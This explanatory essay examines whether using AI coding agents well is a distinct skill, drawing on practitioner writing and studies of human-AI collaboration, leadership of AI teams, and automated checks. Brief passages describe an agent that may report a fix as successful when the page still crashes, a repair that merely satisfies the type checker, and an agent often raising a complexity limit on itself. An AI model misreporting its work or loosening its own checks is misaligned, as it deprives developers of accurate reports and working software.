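# Whether AI-assisted software development rewards a distinct skill

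## Coding agents and the claim that using them well is a skill

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software by running a language model in a loop, with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Professional programmers took up agents in large numbers during 2025 and 2026, and some of the best-known programmers no longer type code by hand. Many say that using agents well is a demanding skill of its own, which some people learn much better than others. Other programmers think that good results come from the judgement competent engineers already had, or that the supposed skill is a set of workarounds for immature tools. The answer matters to employers choosing whom to hire and programmers choosing what to learn.

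### How a coding agent works

A language model is a machine learning model that continues a given text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". It can complete a Python function from its opening in the same way. The model handles text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Vendors charge by the token, and each model can take in only a limited number at a time.

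The prompt is the request a person types. The context is everything the model receives when it produces its next piece of text, including the prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, project files, documentation and the output of earlier commands. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation each time.

On its own, a model can only return text. An agent adds tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "run this command". The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The harness is everything in a coding agent except the model. The vendor builds the loop that repeats these steps, the basic tools, and standing instructions that can run to hundreds of lines. The user builds the rest, for instance by writing down the project's conventions, supplying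 tests or connecting the agent to a database. Willison reckons that a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work.

Suppose an online shop's product page crashes whenever a product has no reviews. A programmer describes the crash in one sentence and asks for a fix. The harness sends the model that sentence, the standing instructions and the list of tools.

1. The model returns a request to search the project for the code that handles reviews. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context.
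2. The model requests the file that the search turned up. In it is a function that divides the sum of the ratings by the number of ratings, which for an unreviewed product means dividing by zero.
3. The model requests an edit, so that the function gives back an empty value when there are no ratings, and then a run of the project's tests.
4. One test fails. The code that draws the page tries to round the average to one decimal place, and Python cannot round an empty value. The error message goes into the context.
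5. The model requests a second edit, and the page now prints "No reviews yet" where the number would stand.
6. The tests run again and pass. The model returns an ordinary message with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

Steps 4 to 6 happened only because somebody had written a test that draws the page for an unreviewed product. Given the same sentence from the programmer but no such test, the agent could easily have stopped after the first edit and reported success, and the page would still have crashed, for a new reason.

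### Three generations of tools

According to a daily.dev summary, Michael Truell, who runs the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, divides the history of AI coding tools into three eras. The earliest tools were autocomplete, which proposed the next few lines for the programmer to accept by pressing Tab. Then came agents that work beside the developer, who types a prompt, watches and replies. The newest agents work alone on a remote machine for longer stretches, often several at once, and the developer reviews the results.

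Agents quickly overtook Tab completion among Cursor's users. In March 2025 Cursor had 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users, and by spring 2026 it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, according to InfoQ (2026). Agents working alone also wrote 35% of the changes that Cursor's own engineers merged into their product. Cursor builds and sells these agents, so its share is probably well above that of ordinary firms. Even so, Cursor admitted when it launched its new interface that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents".

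Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that, as of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex jobs on inference code (the code that runs a trained model). Agents do worse on work that calls for more judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

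### Where the claim came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. In February 2025 he coined "vibe coding" for a way of working in which a person prompts a model, accepts its output and can "forget that the code even exists". People did not see this as a craft, and it appealed because it required so little. The phrase soon spread to any use of AI in programming. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, considers this broader use a mistake because it leaves no word for unreviewed code. Karpathy himself used the term narrowly. In a March 2025 reply, preserved in Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, he wrote that he rarely vibe coded fully and more often still looked at the code.

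By June 2025 Karpathy was endorsing another term, "context engineering", for the work of filling a model's context with the right information for its next step. He called doing this well "highly non-trivial".

Willison made the fuller case that October. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, wanted a name for the opposite of vibe coding, where experienced professionals work faster with agents and still answer for the software. He said that this was difficult, with "plenty of traps to avoid", and listed twelve practices that pay off with agents. Nine of them are habits that good teams had long before language models:

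- automated tests
- planning in advance
- thorough documentation
- careful version control (a record of every change, so that people can undo mistakes)
- automated building and checking
- code review
- manual testing
- research into the possible solutions
- a way to preview a feature before it goes live

Coding agents add a new reason for each of these practices. Documentation, for example, matters more because a model can hold only part of a large project in its context, and a good description of the other parts lets it use them without reading their code.

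The remaining three items depend on the agents themselves. One is what Willison calls "a very weird form of management", in which a person gives a program clear instructions, context and feedback. The others are an instinct for what to hand over and what to do by hand, and a revised sense of how long a project will take. Willison says almost all twelve items are already traits of senior engineers, and that AI tools "amplify existing expertise". Both sides of the debate over whether this is a new skill can cite the essay. It rests on his own experience and what he heard from colleagues, and doesn't compare people who follow the list with people who don't.

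Karpathy was still sceptical in the same month. He said on a podcast that agents could not yet do an employee's work because "they just don't work", and he had found coding agents a net hindrance on nanochat, his small language-model project. But in a late December post, which the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman reprinted as *Karpathy* (2026), he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He sensed that he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly strung together the past year's tools, and his failure to get that boost felt "decidedly like skill issue", gamers' slang used to taunt a player who blames the game for losing. The post lists what a programmer now has to master, including subagents, memory, permissions, plugins and hooks, and compares the whole to a powerful alien tool that "comes with no manual".

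Karpathy presents the tenfold figure as a feeling. The timing also weakens his self-reproach, because the tools changed a great deal in the two months between his blaming them and his blaming himself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in the same month. Opus 4.5 was the first model in Anthropic's agent whose default result Willison found generally right. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) dates the last code he wrote by hand to about then, after almost four decades of programming. Ma (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it in December. Karpathy later wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By that account, most of his gain came from new models, and he got it without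 first mastering the list. Skill could still matter, since a stronger model could also widen the gap between careful and careless users, but the story that made the claim famous can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of better models.

Manrubia (2025), a programmer, raised a further difficulty in his reply, *Back to the starting line*. He asked "Behind whom?", since everyone was starting again at the same moment. He thought the use of AI would become the foundation on which programmers express their other skills, rather than a replacement for them.

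On 4 February 2026, a year after the term "vibe coding" appeared, Karpathy proposed the name "agentic engineering", which stuck, in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces. He chose "agentic" because people now direct agents and write almost no code themselves, and "engineering" to stress that "there is an art and science and expertise to it", as quoted by Noqta. In IBM's *What is agentic engineering?*, Gutowska (2026) describes this expertise as a skill that people can develop and improve. The engineer and author Addy Osmani liked the name partly because an employer could put it in a job description, but he also wrote in *Agentic Engineering* (2026) that the practice disproportionately favours senior engineers and that fundamentals matter "more, not less".

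Karpathy made his strongest version of the claim in April 2026, at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. He said that vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while agentic engineering raises the ceiling, and that people who are very good at it gain far more than tenfold. He suggested that employers test for the skill by having a candidate build a large project with agents, then having ten other agents try to break it. But when asked what separates a mediocre user from an excellent one, Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, answered that the excellent one uses the tools' features and invests in a personal setup, as engineers have always done with their text editors. Configuring an editor well has never been treated as a separate profession, so this answer does little to explain such large gains.

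Karpathy's example of why a person must stay in charge isn't evidence of a new skill either. An agent building a small web app for him credited purchases to users by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the login, though a customer may well use different addresses for each. Karpathy saw that the system needed a permanent user ID, as any good engineer would have in 2015.

### The argument in four premises

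Neither Karpathy nor Willison sets the argument out in steps. For software development with agents to reward a distinct skill, though, four things have to be true:

1. Results depend on what the user arranges around the model.
2. People differ in how well they do this, and ordinary engineering skill does not fully explain the difference.
3. The dependence survives better tools.
4. The ability stays scarce enough to be rewarded.

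Using coding agents well can be a skill only if premise 1 holds, and that premise looks like the easiest of the four to support. Raschka observes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the system around the model matters as much as the model itself, which helps explain why the same model can seem far more capable inside a coding agent than in a plain chat window. However, the vendor builds much of that system, and premise 1 is about the user's contribution.

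Andreas Kling's work on the Ladybird web browser fits the premise better. He used agents to translate part of the browser into another programming language, and Willison reprints his account in *58 posts tagged "agentic-engineering"*. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and required the new code to produce exactly the same output as the old. He had about 25,000 lines in two weeks and would have expected the work to take months by hand. His setup clearly mattered, particularly having the old version and a large existing test suite to check against.

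Kling's success is much weaker evidence for premise 2. An experienced browser engineer working with human colleagues would also decide what to port first and insist on identical output. Supporting the premise would require showing that equally good engineers get different results because of how they use agents, and measuring skill with agents separately from engineering skill is a problem in itself.

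Premise 3 is about time, and Karpathy himself expects some of the person's present share of the work to shrink. He said in April that he saw nothing fundamental to stop models from acquiring taste in code, and that "the labs just haven't done it yet". By November Willison was writing that Fable 5.2's taste almost exactly matched his own. He had also told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game should be a lot more fun. The agent spent twelve hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. His request was basic prompting, with no elaborate setup. A user still had to notice that the game was dull, but players can notice that as readily as engineers.

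Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. For example, searching the web is a real skill, and some people are better at it than others, but hardly anyone earns more for it because enough people do it well enough. Manrubia's remark about the starting line is relevant here, because being early with a new tool looks much like being good at it until others catch up.

One of the two main rival views is that the skill is ordinary engineering judgement applied to a new kind of helper, which would make premise 2 false. The other is that vendors will build the useful arrangements into the tools themselves, which would make premise 3 false.

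## What would make it a distinct skill

Two people can watch the same programmer get excellent work out of an agent and disagree about why. One sees a new skill and the other sees a good engineer. To settle it, they would first have to agree on what a separate skill would look like. Education researchers have a standard, which Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, apply to work with AI: a skill improves with practice and carries over from one task to another. The claim about coding agents needs more than that, because its supporters also think the skill is new and that it matters. That makes four tests:

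1. Some people reliably get better results than others, across different tasks.
2. The abilities they already had do not fully predict the difference.
3. People get better at it with practice.
4. Being better at it changes the software that comes out, or what the software costs to make.

Working with AI agents could be a distinct skill even if it overlaps with programming ability, since most mental abilities overlap. Children who reason well also tend to read well, yet reading is a skill and schools teach it. Finding that good programmers do better with agents would therefore settle little. The test is how much of the difference in people's results with agents remains after accounting for programming ability, and whether that remainder is more than luck. Luck could plausibly explain it, because an agent given the same request twice may write two different programs.

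### Other explanations for good results

Programming ability is the most obvious alternative explanation for success with AI coding tools. An engineer who has seen many crashes can name the likely cause in the request and will notice when the fix is wrong. Domain expertise helps in a similar way. An accountant who asks an agent for an invoicing tool will spot tax rounded at the wrong step, which a better programmer might miss. General intelligence helps with nearly everything, so it probably helps here too.

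A bigger budget can also look like skill. Suppose an agent gets a certain task right half the time. An engineer who can pay for five independent attempts, and has tests that show which one is correct, will succeed about 97% of the time. A colleague who can pay for only one attempt will succeed half the time, even if the two are equally skilled. Finally, knowing one tool's quirks, such as that a particular agent tends to lose track of instructions late in a long session, is useful, but it is knowledge of a product rather than a distinct skill.

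Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured some of these abilities in 100 university students in Zurich and gave them all the same agent. The students rebuilt or extended small web applications by describing what they wanted, and they never saw the code. The grades of their finished applications had a correlation of 0.39 with their scores on a computer science test, 0.35 with a general reasoning test and 0.29 with a graded essay, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Computer science and writing scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in application grades.

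The other 79% can't all be credited to a new skill, because it also reflects luck in what the agent produced, a single grader's judgement, and the time limit. Several students ran out of time just short of a working solution. The students who used language models most often also did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.26). If using AI built the skill, they should have done better. Their usage figures were self-reported, though, and covered all uses of language models. The heavy users also wrote weaker essays, so the result may only mean that weaker writers use AI more.

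### Three hard cases

If two engineers code equally well by hand but get very different results from the same agent on the same budget, that looks like the clearest possible case of a distinct skill. *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a similar result outside programming, in a field experiment by KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers had an AI agent do some professional work alone, then had 523 early-career professionals do the work with the same agent. Of these, 50.1% beat the agent's solo result, 25.8% roughly matched it and 24.1% did worse. The bottom group scored as well as the top group on every foundational skill. Both groups criticised the agent's output, but the bottom group often did so over irrelevant points or in ways that steered it wrong.

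That result is striking but should be treated with some care. KPMG now runs a firm-wide training programme to teach the top group's habits, so it has a stake in the gap being real and teachable. And if researchers sort people by how well they did, some at the top will have been lucky. To check for luck, the two engineers should swap tasks and do several more. If the same one keeps doing better, the difference is reliable. Even then, it might come from an ability nobody measured, such as clear writing or skill at managing people.

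A second engineer does well with agents only in a codebase that has good tests. One way to find out whether the skill lies in her or in the project is to move people around. If her colleagues also do well in that codebase, and she does badly elsewhere, the project explains most of her success. But if she moves to a neglected codebase, starts by writing the tests she needs, and is doing well again a month later, the ability is hers, because she can recreate the conditions she depends on. It may still not be a new ability, since good engineers wrote tests long before there were agents.

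The same problem arises with written instructions. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), two projects that adopted agents in the same way may differ substantially in whether anyone has added rules and configuration files for the agents to follow. A newcomer to the better-prepared project gets those files on the first day. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested skill files built from records of developers' past sessions. It compared agents that used a developer's own file, another developer's file, one generic file pooled from everyone, or no file. The generic file did best, with a task-completion score of 68.38, 3.11 points higher than with no file. The gain is small, but it shows that some know-how can go into a file that anyone can copy. Once everyone has the file, that know-how no longer gives an edge to the people who supplied it.

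The last case is a trick that stops working. An engineer discovers that her agent writes better code if she asks for a plan and then starts a fresh session to carry it out. The next release does this automatically, and her advantage disappears. The trick fails the first test because it never carried over to anything else, but her ability to find tricks might pass. One could check whether the same people pull ahead after each new release without spending more hours on it than others.

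### Ability alone and ability with AI

The most careful attempt to separate the two abilities is Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). (This is Ben Weidmann, not Theo Weidmann of the Zurich experiment.) They analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with a chat model, which was randomly chosen to be either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People earned ten cents for each right answer.

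Their statistical model belongs to a family called item response theory. Each person has a number for ability, each question has a number for difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and if ability is one unit lower it is 27%. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities:

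- Alone: chance of a right answer = logistic(θ − β)
- With AI: chance of a right answer = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

Here θ is the person's solo ability and β is how hard the question is for someone working alone. κ is the person's ability with AI, and γ is how much harder or easier AI makes the question. The logistic function turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of answering correctly. If AI makes a question of difficulty 0 neither harder nor easier, someone with a solo ability of 0 and an ability with AI of 1 would answer it correctly half the time alone and 73% of the time with AI.

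On average, about five people answered each question alone and fifteen answered it with AI. This overlap lets the model separate a question's difficulty from the ability of the people who answered it. Three solo answers give little evidence of a person's ability, so the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore draw conclusions only about the whole group.

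They then fitted a simpler version in which each person has a single ability for both conditions. The two-ability version was clearly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting. So being good at these questions and being good at answering them with AI are different but related abilities.

It is harder to say how closely ability alone and ability with AI are related. Their correlation was 0.34 in the full data. Among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three, it was 0.64, the highest estimate in the paper, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 0.79. Riedl and Weidmann use the top of that range to be cautious. Squaring 0.79 gives about 62%, so solo ability leaves at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unpredicted. That share would be 59% at a correlation of 0.64 and 88% at 0.34.

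The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.64 when the measurement of solo ability improved, which is a reason to trust the cautious figure over the others. Noise in that measurement can make two related abilities look less related than they are. The model is supposed to allow for this noise, and the estimates of solo ability from the two sets of three questions were similar (a correlation of 0.82). But we don't know what the result would have been with twenty solo questions.

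Alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by about 16. Much of the gain with GPT-4o could come from pasting in the question and copying the answer, which takes no skill. But people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. After Riedl and Weidmann controlled for how often the AI alone got each question right, 73% of the spread in people's ability with AI remained. They also estimated that ability separately on questions the AI could and could not solve, and the two estimates correlated at 0.80. This is good evidence for the first test, at least within one kind of task.

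With AI, the variance in ability shrank by about 59%, and the weakest solo performers gained the most. Part of this narrowing is an artefact, because people who already get most multiple-choice questions right have little room to improve. A given advantage in solo ability helped roughly half as much with AI as without it. The part of collaborative ability that solo ability did not predict helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann therefore think AI makes differences in solo ability matter less and differences in this part of collaborative ability matter more.

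Riedl and Weidmann argue that people who collaborate better with AI work out what it knows and what it needs to be told. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what someone else knows or intends "theory of mind". A person who types "answer this question" without pasting in the question shows none of it, while one who writes "I'm a beginner in physics" or challenges a doubtful answer shows more. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate each person's prompts from 0 to 5 for such signs. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear relation to how well people did alone. People also got better responses from the AI on questions where their prompts showed more of these signs than usual for them.

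However, the ratings are based on the prompts, and a clear prompt may get a good response whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the prompts' length, effort and spelling, the association grew stronger, but they say they cannot establish causation.

They also analysed a second dataset, in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI and could not reply to it. People gained only where the AI was right, and they varied nearly as much in how readily they took the advice as in their own judgement. So an engineer who accepts whatever a coding agent produces will seem to become more skilled each time the vendor releases a better model.

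The main experiment was very different from software development. People answered multiple-choice questions in a chat window, with no files to edit or tests to run. Riedl and Weidmann list software development as future work. The models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are also old. Both came out in 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 would answer most of these questions correctly by itself, leaving a human partner little to add. The experiment shows that ability with AI can differ from ability alone, and how one might measure it. How large the difference is among professional programmers is not yet known.

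### Managing agents and managing people

The second test covers all the abilities people already had, not only solo problem-solving. Good managers also work out what a partner knows and ask for the missing part. Riedl and Weidmann took the idea from research on human teams, where theory of mind is the most robust predictor of how much an individual helps the team, but they did not measure how well their participants lead people.

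Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, directly compared leading people with leading AI agents. Their 249 participants each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers, which ran on GPT-4o. Each team had to solve puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each member had some clues that the others lacked, and followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, combine the clues and give the answer. Leaders whose skill was one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%.

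The people who led AI teams well were mostly the people who led human teams well. The correlation was 0.81 after correction for measurement error, and still 0.69 after the researchers removed the effect of solo puzzle ability, reasoning ability and typing speed. Leaders of both kinds of team tended to do better if they reasoned well, read other people's emotions well and made good decisions about who should do what. In both, good leaders also asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they did not write more words.

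This points to an existing managerial ability. If it carries over to coding agents, much of what Riedl and Weidmann could not predict from solo ability might be ordinary skill at leading people. Osmani (2026), a practitioner, takes a similar view in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, arguing that the skills of a strong technical lead "translate directly to AI coding". The article names four: writing a clear brief, deciding what to delegate, checking work early and asking for regular short reports.

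The match is only partial, though, because squaring 0.69 gives 48%, so about half of the variation in leading AI teams, after accounting for solo skills, was not shared with leading people. Warm and positive language clearly helped with human followers, but much less, if at all, with AI ones. The researchers also designed the AI followers to stand in for people, which makes skill with people more likely to carry over. Those followers only held clues and answered questions, whereas a coding agent does the work itself, and the person in charge has to judge a large amount of code that may look right but be wrong. An excellent manager who cannot read code might lead these puzzle teams well and still approve a program with many security flaws.

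Evidence on managers suggests that asking for volunteers may be a poor way for a company to find its best agent users. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned managers to teams and measured how much each manager added. People who had volunteered to manage did worse than people who got the role by chance. Weidmann, Xu and Deming found that overconfident people were also keener to lead AI teams.

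### Whether practice improves it

The evidence on practice is more limited. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers from one organisation wrote significantly better prompts for small coding problems after an hour with an AI tutor. The study did not compare the tutor with any other form of teaching, and better prompts for isolated problems do not necessarily mean better software.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) follows developers at a company through two days of work with a coding agent. Inexperience with agents held them back considerably. By the second day, the quality and readability of their code had moved closer to those of code written without AI, but the gap in how well the code worked mostly remained. The researchers also reconfigured the agent between the two days, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the developers.

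Ikram and colleagues ran the largest test of practice with real coding agents, using 2,774 sessions in which professional developers worked on real projects. They had a language model describe the developers' habits, then scored each session on the ten habits that best told developers apart. A developer's earlier success predicted about 6% of the variation in how well a session went. The ten habits had a real but small effect, adding 3.4 percentage points.

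Giving the agent a specific, limited task was associated with better results. Similarly, *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises a study that observed 19 developers using Cursor and found that those who split a task into parts did better than those who handed over the whole task. Supplying diagnostic evidence was associated with worse results, probably because people paste in error messages when a session is already going badly.

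Scores stayed flat or fell slightly across successive sessions, although people should have picked up the habits over time if they were a skill. Ikram and colleagues also looked at students working with an AI tutor, and the habits that predicted exam results in one semester mostly did not predict them in the other. The researchers conclude that the habits do not meet the usual definition of a skill.

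The study does not rule out a skill that improves with practice, because nobody gave the developers feedback on how they used the agent and the records cover a short period. Professionals who use agents every day may already have learned most of what there is to learn, in which case their scores would stay as flat over time as those of people who never learn anything. Telling the two apart would take a longer study that starts with beginners, or one that gives people feedback and checks whether their software improves.

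## Types, tests and other automatic checks

The user or the user's colleagues have to supply checks, such as the test that rescued the repair of the shop's product page. Checks are therefore a good place to start examining premise 1, the claim that results depend on what people arrange around the model.

### How a check steers the agent

Here is the product-page code as it might look after the agent's first edit:

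```python
def average_rating(ratings: list[int]) -> float | None:
    if not ratings:
        return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)

def rating_label(ratings: list[int]) -> str:
    return f"{round(average_rating(ratings), 1)} stars"
```

The notes after the colons and arrows are type definitions, which state what kind of value goes into a function and what kind comes out. `average_rating` takes a list of whole numbers and returns either a decimal number or `None`, Python's empty value. A type checker checks these definitions for conflicts without running the program. Here it would report that `round` needs a number but may receive `None`. The agent learns which line is wrong and why, even if nobody on the team has thought about products without reviews.

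The message doesn't tell the agent what the shop wants, though. The quickest repair is to put 0 in place of the empty value. That satisfies the type checker, and the page now advertises every new product with "0 stars". A test can catch this:

```python
def test_unreviewed_product():
    assert rating_label([]) == "No reviews yet"
```

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. This one fails and reports that the code returned "0 stars" instead of "No reviews yet", which more or less determines the next edit.

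Linters and structural rules check how code is written, not what it does. A linter scans for patterns a team wants to avoid, such as very long functions. A structural rule limits which parts of a project may use which others. For example, it might prevent the code that draws pages from reading the database directly.

The people who set up these checks can also put advice in the error messages. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes trying this on an internal analytics dashboard in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). When the agent broke one of her structural rules, the error message explained the project's whole layering scheme, and the agent corrected itself. Her linter messages also allowed the agent to raise a limit slightly if rewriting the code seemed pointless. It rarely did so, except with the limit on function complexity, which it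 raised often. Böckeler later discovered that she had added no guidance to that one message. This is a single developer's observation, but it suggests that the wording of a failure message can matter as much as the rule.

### Guides and sensors

In an earlier article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler sorts the things a user can add to an agent into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which report on what it has done. Either can be deterministic, meaning based on an ordinary program that gives the same answer every time, or can depend on a model's judgement.

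| | Deterministic | Made by a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide** | a script that sets up a new project in the team's standard layout | coding conventions in an instruction file, which the model has to interpret |
| **Sensor** | type checker, tests, linter, structural rules | an AI code reviewer |

A team that has only guides never finds out whether the agent followed them, while an agent that has only sensors keeps making and correcting the same mistakes. Deterministic sensors are fast enough to run on every change. An AI reviewer is slower and may give different results from one run to the next, but it can detect when two differently written functions do the same job, which a linter usually can't.

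According to Böckeler, neither kind of sensor reliably catches some of the most serious failures, including a misdiagnosed bug, an unnecessary feature and a misunderstood instruction. No sensor can establish that software is correct if nobody specified what they wanted. Displaying "0 stars" for an unreviewed product would pass the type checker, the linter and any structural rule. It fails only because somebody decided what the page should display instead, and the shop's manager could have made that decision as well as any engineer.

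### What retrying achieves

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much checks are worth. Suppose that each attempt by an agent is independent of the others, that the agent retries until the checks pass, and that correct work always passes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *c* the share of wrong attempts that the checks catch. Then

share of accepted work that is right = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

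If an agent gets 60 of 100 attempts right, and automatic checks reject half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, 60 of the 80 accepted answers are right. If the checks reject nine in ten of the wrong answers, 60 of the 64 accepted answers are right, and each accepted answer takes about 1.6 attempts on average.

| Agent right per attempt | No checks | Checks catch half the errors | Checks catch nine in ten |
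|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |

Strong checks add 34 percentage points for the 60% agent but only 4.5 for the 95% agent, so on any given task, checks should matter less as models improve. But people also give better models harder tasks. OpenAI's agents still fail three in four complex jobs on inference code, which puts them in the top row of the table. People also hand over more work, which adds errors. The 95% agent would have to deliver seven or eight times as much accepted work as the 60% agent before strong checks prevented as many errors.

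The attempts are not independent in practice. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, compared two runs of GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model solved 359 in each run. If the runs had been independent, the second should have solved about 72% of the 141 issues the first had failed, but it solved 27, or 19%. The two runs used slightly different prompts, which if anything should have made their results less alike. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a milder case where an agent had to supply programs with machine-checked proofs. Single attempts succeeded 72.6% of the time, so four independent attempts would have solved over 99% of the problems, but the agent solved 90.3% in four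 attempts.

This matters because an agent that misunderstands a task may keep misunderstanding it. Suppose an agent always gets the same 60 of 100 tasks right and always gets the other 40 wrong, in a different way each time, and checks catch half of the wrong versions. After one attempt at each task, 75% of the accepted work is right, as before. If the agent then retries the 20 rejected tasks until something passes, a wrong version eventually gets through on every one, and the figure falls back to 60%. It is therefore better to limit the number of retries and have a person look at the tasks that still fail.

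Failure messages have the opposite effect. An agent that reads "expected 'No reviews yet'" is far more likely to get its next attempt right than one that retries without knowing what failed. Good messages can therefore help more than the formula suggests.

### Experiments with compilers and types

A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 small tasks in C, first with a single attempt and then with up to five rounds of compiler messages. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but the programs came no closer in meaning to the reference solutions. The loop stopped as soon as a program compiled, so nothing prompted the agents to improve anything else.

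*PROBE* (2026) found that compiler messages raised the share of programs passing their tests by about 5 percentage points. These messages make it easy to fix a missing import, but not a wrong algorithm. A general-purpose model gained the most. Related models trained specifically for code made fewer low-level mistakes to begin with, so the compiler reported fewer errors for them to fix.

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that types have become a common safety feature for people who work with AI tools. In the same spirit, ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best for LLM-based generation?* (2026) argues that a language designed for AI should have as many guardrails as possible built in. If they are right, agents should do better in languages that require types. Direct comparisons mostly fail to show this:

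- Yusuke Endoh, who helps develop the Ruby language, had Anthropic's agent Claude Code write the same program in 13 languages over 600 runs. Languages with compulsory types were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive, according to InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026). On DEV Community Endoh limits the result to prototype-sized tasks, and two of his tests passed whatever value the program produced.
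- Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five models on 100 contest problems in four languages, with all the tests visible. Success rates were similar across languages for nearly every model. OCaml, a strictly typed but less common language, cost 28% to 69% more tokens than Python, partly because agents kept writing code that didn't compile.
- *LoLBench* (2026) set 28 agents to work on large systems. On average they passed 48.5% of the target tests in C and C++, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python and only 6% in Java. Java, C++ and Rust all require types. The tasks differed from language to language, so this doesn't rank the languages, but types clearly don't sort the results.

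*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It tracked one company's Python and TypeScript codebase as the team switched from Anthropic's Opus to a weaker model run on the company's own machines. The share of changes that were repairs rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in the Python part, and from 41.7% to 63.3% in the TypeScript part, where a compiler checks the types. The two parts do different jobs, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the results fit the retry arithmetic, which predicts that checks make little difference with a strong model and a large difference with a weak one.

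Checks can also do harm if they are wrong. Types can be enforced while the model is still writing, by blocking any word that would lead to a type error. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reported that this cut compile errors by more than half and produced more working programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) and found that it produced fewer working programs. On one set of problems, the strongest model solved about 82% without the constraint and about 72% with it. The constraint covered only part of the TypeScript language, so it also blocked valid code and pushed the models into code they would normally avoid. A constraint that blocked no valid code helped by 2.5% for a large model and up to 54% for a small one.

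### Experiments with tests

Many agents write their own tests as they work, but asking for more of them may not help an agent solve more problems. Chen and colleagues told two models to write new test files and two others not to, then compared each with its usual behaviour on the 500 issues. The number solved changed by 0, −5, −13 and −9, none of which was statistically significant. One of the models that stopped writing tests used 49% fewer input tokens. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. An agent's own test can show what the code does, but the agent writes both from the same understanding of the task, so the test adds no information about what the user wanted.

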